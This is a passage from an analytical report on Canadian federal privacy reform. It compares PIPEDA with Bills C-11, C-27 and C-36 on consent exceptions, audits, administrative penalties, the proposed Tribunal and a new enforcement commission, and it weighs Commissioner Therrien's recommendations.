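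Section 9 required every company to have a privacy management program, defined as the policies and procedures it had put in place to meet its obligations. The OPC objected that this described what companies do without setting a standard for it. Recommendation 20 would have required a program "to ensure compliance". A company that misused data would have broken other sections of the law whatever its program, so the amendment would mainly have let the regulator act on a bad program before it caused harm. Recommendation 22 would have required companies to design products with privacy in mind and to assess the impact of high-risk activities. The OPC limited the assessments to those activities because requiring them for everything would burden small firms.

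The rules on audits were more restrictive. Under section 96, the Commissioner could audit a company only with reasonable grounds to believe it had already broken the law. This high threshold was odd, because an audit could lead only to non-binding recommendations. Section 10 let the Commissioner ask to see a company's policies and procedures, but section 110 prohibited using them as grounds for a complaint or an audit. If the Commissioner had asked Nadia's broker for its policies and procedures and found none for checking accuracy, the Commissioner could have suggested improvements but could not have opened a case on that basis.

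Recommendations 47 to 49 would have let the Commissioner start investigations to "ensure compliance", carry out audits on reasonable notice, and use what companies disclosed. The OPC cited similar powers in Alberta, Quebec, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia. The government's own Department of Justice had also suggested audits on reasonable notice for federal public bodies.

One argument for section 110 is that companies might not ask a regulator for advice if the conversation could lead to an investigation. The OPC replied that its existing advisory service reserved the right to refer serious violations for investigation, that companies were satisfied with these terms, and that it had never needed to refer one. This is weak evidence, because the companies with the most to hide probably never asked for advice. But the argument hardly applies to documents the regulator demands under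 section 10, and the OPC's fallback proposal would have lifted section 110's restriction completely for those.

Like PIPEDA, Bill C-11 did not provide for proactive audits. Charland and colleagues record that Therrien had been asking for inspections that did not require grounds since at least his 2018–2019 annual report.

### The case for flexibility

The government member who praised the bill at second reading wanted to reserve consent for choices that matter. Thompson similarly explained the exceptions as a response to "data-intensive business models" and to people's trouble with privacy policies, and called the exempted activities "well understood and common". In the preamble to Bill C-27, reproduced in Fasken's *Bill C-27*, the government argued on economic grounds that organizations of all sizes need "an agile regulatory framework" to help them comply and innovate.

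The OPC accepted most of this. The argument works well for network security or the delivery of an order, where asking for consent achieves little. It does not justify paragraph 18(2)(e), which named no activity. Thompson expected the exclusion of marketing to concern many businesses, so some may have thought section 18 too narrow.

### What the later bills changed

In November 2022, a government speaker told the House that the government had listened to stakeholders and made changes to improve the bill (openparliament.ca, 2022). Several changes in Bill C-27 addressed Therrien's objections about consent. The text published by the Parliament of Canada required companies to use plain language that the people they deal with "would reasonably be expected to understand". This restored part of the old test. The requirement applied to the wording of a notice, not to whether people understood what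 they were agreeing to, but companies still had to state the consequences, so the result was fairly close to section 6.1. The bill also deleted "the organization establishes that", as Recommendation 12 proposed. It did not require purposes to be specific or explicit.

Bill C-27 removed both paragraphs in section 18 that the OPC had criticized and added an exception for legitimate interests. It also barred companies from relying on implied consent for activities covered by section 18, so a company that did not meet the section's conditions could not claim that people had silently agreed. Bill C-36 keeps these changes and revises the new exception. The same two general conditions apply to all three versions in the table.

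| | Bill C-11, s. 18(2)(e) | Bill C-27, s. 18(3)–(5) | Bill C-36, s. 18(3)–(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed without consent | Collection and use | Collection and use | Collection, use and disclosure |
| Justification | Consent is impracticable because there is no direct relationship | A legitimate interest outweighs any potential adverse effect on the person | A legitimate interest outweighs any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect on the person |
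| Steps beforehand | None specified | Identify likely adverse effects and take reasonable measures against them | Describe the interest, carry out a privacy impact assessment and take reasonable measures against adverse effects |
| What the regulator can request | Nothing specified | The company's assessment | The description and the assessment |

Bill C-36 comes close to meeting three of the OPC's four conditions for such an exception. It calls privacy a fundamental right, requires an impact assessment and includes a balancing test, although the test weighs "adverse effect" and does not mention rights. It does not provide for proactive audits. Section 118 still requires reasonable grounds, though it now extends to a company that is "likely to contravene" the law, and section 87 is headed "Prohibition — use for initiating complaint or audit". The new regulator could ask for a company's impact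 assessment without any grounds, which partly makes up for this, but the assessment would not show whether the company did what it had written. Section 9 still sets no standard for a privacy management program.

The bill has no successor to section 39, and it drops Bill C-27's exception for statistics and research. A company that wanted to give de-identified health data to a university might have to show a legitimate interest of its own. This is stricter than Therrien wanted, since he had supported section 39. The bill also leaves out Recommendation 16's limit on publicly available information.

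Bill C-36 adds disclosure to the exception, which solves the problem of search engines but also makes it possible for data brokers to sell personal information without consent. Nadia's broker would have to publish a description of the activity, assess the harm that wrong estimates could cause, including refused loans, and conclude that its own interest outweighed that harm. But the broker would make this judgment itself, and it might go unchallenged until the regulator asked for the assessment or somebody complained.

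## Penalties, the Tribunal and the time a case would take

Companies that break PIPEDA's rules risk little, because the largest possible fine is $100,000 and only a few offences carry it. Bill C-11 would have allowed fines of tens of millions of dollars. Therrien did not object to the amounts, but he criticized the bill because companies could break its most important rules without risking an administrative penalty, and any fine for breaking them might take more than seven years.

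### The two kinds of fine

Charland and colleagues describe two routes to a financial penalty. On the first, the OPC would complete an inquiry into a complaint and recommend an administrative penalty, and the Tribunal would decide whether to impose it. The maximum was $10 million or 3% of the company's gross global revenue for the previous financial year, whichever was higher. On the second, prosecutors would take the company to a criminal court, which could fine it up to $25 million or 5% of revenue. The limits were $20 million and 4% under the simpler summary procedure. A company with revenue of $2 billion therefore risked up to $60 million on the first route and up to $100 million on the second.

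Criminal fines were for companies that obstructed the OPC, disobeyed its orders or broke one of five provisions, such as the ban on re-identifying people from de-identified data. Administrative penalties were for the violations listed in section 93(1) of Bill C-11's CPPA:

- collecting more information than the company's purposes require (section 13)
- using or disclosing information for a new purpose without valid consent (section 14(1))
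- making people consent to more than a product or service needs (section 15(5))
- obtaining consent by deception (section 16)
- keeping information too long (section 53)
- failing to dispose of information on request, or to pass the request on to service providers (sections 55(1) and 55(3))
- protecting information poorly (section 57(1))
- failing to report a security breach to the OPC or to the people affected (sections 58(1) and 58(3))

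The list omitted the basic duty to obtain valid consent, the limits on the exceptions to consent, the duty to have a privacy management program and the rule that purposes must be appropriate. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Submission on C-11* (2021), Therrien called the scheme "completely ineffective". That overstates the problem, since the list covered poor security and three of its provisions concerned consent. Oddly, though, a company risked a penalty if it tricked people into consenting but not if it never asked them. Clearview AI never asked for consent, and Therrien told the ethics committee on 10 May that failures like Clearview's would escape administrative penalties, which he found "rather hard to understand" (openparliament.ca).

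The right to an explanation of an automated decision was not on the list either. If Nadia's lender had ignored her request for one, the OPC could have ordered it to answer but could not have recommended a penalty. Destroying the personal information she had asked to see would have been riskier for the lender, because section 69, which required it to keep that information, was one of the five provisions that carried criminal fines.

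Recommendation 38 would have allowed administrative penalties for potentially every violation of Part 1 of the CPPA, which contained all of companies' duties, including the duty to explain. The OPC had compared the rules in the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Quebec, Ontario and California and found no other list of violations subject to penalties as narrow as the bill's. It also found no legal obstacle to a longer list.

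### From complaint to fine

The OPC estimated how long a consent case would take under Bill C-11. It allowed two years to investigate the complaint, hold an inquiry and issue an order. The company could then appeal to the Tribunal and, if it lost, ask the Federal Court to review that decision. If the court upheld the order, the company would have some time to comply. A criminal investigation could begin only if the company knowingly disobeyed the order, and prosecutors would then decide whether a trial was in the public interest. The table gives the estimates in years and compares them with three other cases.

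| Stage | Consent violation, Bill C-11 | Listed violation, Bill C-11 | Most violations, as proposed | Settlement, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and inquiry | 2 | 2 | 2 | Up to 2 |
| Appeal to the Tribunal | 1.5 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Review by the Federal Court | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Time to comply | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Criminal investigation | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Prosecutors' review | 0.5 | – | – | – |
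| Trial | 1 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **7.5** | **5** | **3.5** | **About 2** |

These are the OPC's estimates, and it did not publish supporting data. The first three columns assume that the company contests every stage and loses. Therrien told the committee that a fine would take about seven years under the bill and roughly two under his model, but this compares a company that fights to the end with one that settles. For a company that fights to the end under both systems, the figures are 7.5 and 3.5 years. Adding breaches of the consent rules to the list of punishable violations would save 2.5 of those four years, and abolishing the Tribunal would save the other 1.5.

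The estimates understate the problem in another respect. The criminal fine at the end of the process would punish a company for disobeying the order rather than for how it handled people's data. A company could collect data without consent, fight the case for five years, obey the order within the next six months and pay no fine.

It was also unclear who would carry out the criminal investigation. The federal prosecution service told the OPC that it does not investigate offences, and the OPC feared that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police would have more urgent work. In Recommendation 52, the OPC asked Parliament to consider giving it the tools to carry out these investigations.

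Not all of Therrien's proposals would have made cases faster. Bill C-11 gave the OPC one year to finish a case, with an extension of at most one more year. He wanted to remove the limit on extensions, arguing that the parties sometimes cause delays and that a deadline could force a decision on an incomplete file. That is a fair point, but it weakens his argument for reform, which relied heavily on speed.

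### The argument over the Tribunal

The Tribunal would have had three to six members, appointed by Cabinet on the minister's recommendation. Only one of them would have needed experience in information and privacy law. On appeal, the Tribunal could have imposed a penalty even if the OPC had not recommended one.

The government said that the Tribunal would make the system fair to companies while giving consumers quick remedies. The fairness argument is serious because, without the Tribunal, a single office would investigate a company, decide whether it had broken the law and set a fine of up to 3% of its revenue. Lawyers at Dentons noted that the OPC could choose its own procedure in an inquiry and would not have to follow the usual rules of evidence, although the CPPA referred to fairness and natural justice. A speaker in the House, quoted in openparliament.ca's *C-11*, praised the bill's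 gradual approach to enforcement for its "fairness, transparency and meaningful opportunities on all sides" to achieve compliance.

Therrien replied that the Federal Court already protected companies from unfair decisions. He knew of no other jurisdiction with an administrative tribunal between the privacy regulator and the courts. Regulators elsewhere, including in some provinces, keep their investigators separate from the people who decide cases. He added that in almost forty years, a court had only once found that his office had breached natural justice.

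The record is less impressive than it sounds because the OPC's findings under PIPEDA were not binding, so companies had little reason to go to court. Dentons' lawyers noted that companies could not appeal the findings either, and that judicial review rarely had much chance of succeeding. In a judicial review, the court also normally considers whether a decision was reasonable, not whether it was right. A company facing a $60 million fine could reasonably want a fuller appeal, though the Federal Court could hear one without a new tribunal.

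Therrien's better argument was that companies would have less reason to settle under Bill C-11. A company that expects to lose has a reason to negotiate if the regulator can impose fines itself. Under the bill, the OPC could only threaten to recommend a fine, and the company would have two more chances to avoid it, so Therrien expected companies to "play things out". The bill made this worse by ruling out settlements once an inquiry had begun. Recommendation 35 would have allowed settlements at any point before an order. They could have included a penalty, and would have had the force of a court order once the OPC registered them.

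Therrien's main request was to drop the Tribunal and let the OPC impose penalties (Recommendation 36). If Parliament insisted on a tribunal, he wanted most of its members to be sitting or retired judges and the rest to have privacy experience among them. Challenges to its decisions would go straight to the Federal Court of Appeal, removing one stage to offset the one the Tribunal added. He offered the Competition Tribunal as a model, although it can have up to six judges and eight lay members, so judges need not be a majority. Recommendation 37 would have guaranteed the OPC the right to appear before the Tribunal. Without that right, a person with little money might have had to defend an OPC order alone against a large company.

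### Fines for breaking vague rules

Lengthening the list of punishable violations could also be unfair, because some rules, such as the one about "appropriate" purposes, are open to interpretation, and a company may not know that it is breaking one. Therrien answered that a rule precise enough to be constitutional is precise enough to support a penalty. He also suggested a practical solution from the United Kingdom, where the regulator can either fine a company at once or first send an enforcement notice explaining what it must do, then fine it if it ignores the notice.

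Therrien described this proposal in two ways. In his opening message, he said penalties would follow a notice that gave the company "a last opportunity to comply with the law", but in Recommendation 38 he said the OPC would send a notice only "when appropriate". The second version is better because if every company were entitled to a warning, each could break the law until the OPC noticed, stop when told to and pay no penalty. Therrien had criticized the bill's system of orders for the same weakness.

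The Commissioner also objected to section 93(3), which ruled out a penalty if the company had complied with an approved certification program. These programs were supposed to protect people at least as well as the law did, so he could not see how a company could follow one and still break the law. He recommended deleting the section (Recommendation 40).

### Lawsuits and the choice of cases

Section 106 let people sue for damages, but only after the OPC or the Tribunal had found a violation or a court had fined the company for one. By the OPC's estimates, Nadia would have waited two years to sue her lender, or three and a half if the lender appealed to the Tribunal. If the OPC had declined to investigate, she could not have used section 106.

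Therrien expected this rule to bring his office many more complaints, from people who mainly wanted permission to sue. Recommendation 41 was modelled on the Official Languages Act. People would still have to complain to the OPC first, but they could go to court once it had reported its results, refused to investigate, or gone six months without answering. For data breaches, Recommendation 34 would have let the OPC itself order a company to compensate people. The submission did not discuss what easier lawsuits would cost businesses, or what would happen if a court and the OPC disagreed about the same conduct.

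Therrien wanted the freedom to turn down complaints and spend the time on the practices he thought most harmful. Bill C-11 would instead have given the OPC more compulsory work, including reviewing industry codes of practice and advising any company on its privacy program if asked. Recommendation 42 would have let the OPC drop a case whenever an investigation was "not warranted" in the circumstances, as regulators in Alberta and Australia can. Recommendation 41 was also meant to make this power acceptable, since people whose complaints the OPC dropped would still have had a remedy.

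Four smaller recommendations also concerned workload. The first three would have let the OPC refuse requests for advice (Recommendation 43), charge a fee for reviewing codes (44) and set its own procedures for approving them (45). Section 108 required the OPC to consider a company's size and revenue in everything it did, and Therrien worried that companies would use this to challenge his decisions in court. Recommendation 46 would have changed the requirement to an encouragement.

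### What Bill C-27 changed

Bill C-27 kept the two routes and the maximum fines. It added the basic duty to obtain consent and the duty to have a privacy management program to the list of punishable violations, but still left out inappropriate purposes and the right to an explanation. It also kept the Tribunal, but required at least three members with experience in privacy law instead of one.

According to DLA Piper, the OPC would still have had to recommend penalties to the Tribunal, and critics argued that this division weakened enforcement and slowed cases. In 2023 Dufresne gave the House committee studying the bill the options of letting his office impose fines, subject to review by the Federal Court, or sending the Tribunal's decisions directly to the Federal Court of Appeal. When the bill died, committee members still disagreed about whether to have a Tribunal.

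### A new commission in Bill C-36

Bill C-36 has no Tribunal and keeps the maximum fines in Bill C-11. Section 113 adds inappropriate purposes to the list of punishable violations, so a company that behaved like Clearview could face a penalty on two grounds. The list also includes the general duty of openness in section 62(1), which probably covers the public account of automated decision systems. The list still omits section 63, so a lender that refused to explain a decision to Nadia, or to let her write to an employee who could review it, would risk a fine only if it later disobeyed an order.

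The bill would move enforcement from the OPC to a five-member Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. One member, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate complaints and send companies notices of contravention, which could include a penalty. The company would have at least 30 days to ask the Commission for a review, and could then appeal to the Federal Court, which could substitute its own decision.

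This gives companies a fuller appeal than judicial review does. But a contested case would still go through three stages, with the Commission's review in place of the Tribunal's. If the review took as long as the OPC had expected the Tribunal to take, the case would again last five years. The process would be faster mainly for uncontested cases, because the penalty in the notice becomes final without a hearing. Companies could also settle after receiving a notice, much as Recommendation 35 proposed.

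The separation between investigator and judge is incomplete. The new commissioner could not hear reviews, but the other members could, including any who worked with the commissioner in the Commission's privacy division.

Section 98 of the bill comes close to Therrien's Recommendation 42 by letting the commissioner refuse a complaint when an investigation is "unnecessary having regard to all the circumstances". The bill does not meet the request he paired with it, because people could still sue under the bill only after a finding of a violation, a conviction or certain settlements. Someone whose complaint the commissioner refused would have to find another law to sue under. The bill follows Recommendation 46 least, since the new regulator must consider the size and revenue of companies where relevant, and also "economic growth, competition and innovation".

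Most of the criticism has been about who would enforce the law. Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, objected that five Cabinet appointees would regulate both speech on the largest online platforms and how every organization in Canada handles personal information. A lawyer writing for privacylawyer.ca (2026) called the change "a big shift" after nearly 25 years with an independent officer of Parliament at the centre of privacy regulation. The campaign group OpenMedia, in *Fix Bill C-36*, complains that the Commission would report to Solomon, the minister also responsible for attracting investment in artificial intelligence.

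According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's New Privacy Regulator*, the government's reason for combining the two jobs is that privacy and online safety overlap on matters such as age checks, deepfakes and the protection of children. This overlap is a reason for two regulators to cooperate, but it does not explain why the OPC could not be one of them.

Cabinet appoints the Privacy Commissioner too, but both Houses of Parliament must approve the choice. Bill C-36 requires no such approval for the Commission's members, though Cabinet could remove them only for cause. Critics have a more specific reason for concern in section 78, which requires the Commission to consult the minister when it writes enforcement guidance, including on when to open a case and how to use penalties.

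Dufresne has been more reserved. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), issued the day the bill was introduced, he welcomed its "stronger enforcement powers". He noted that his office would lose its responsibility for the private sector, but neither supported nor opposed the change. He said he would give Parliament his recommendations after studying the bill.
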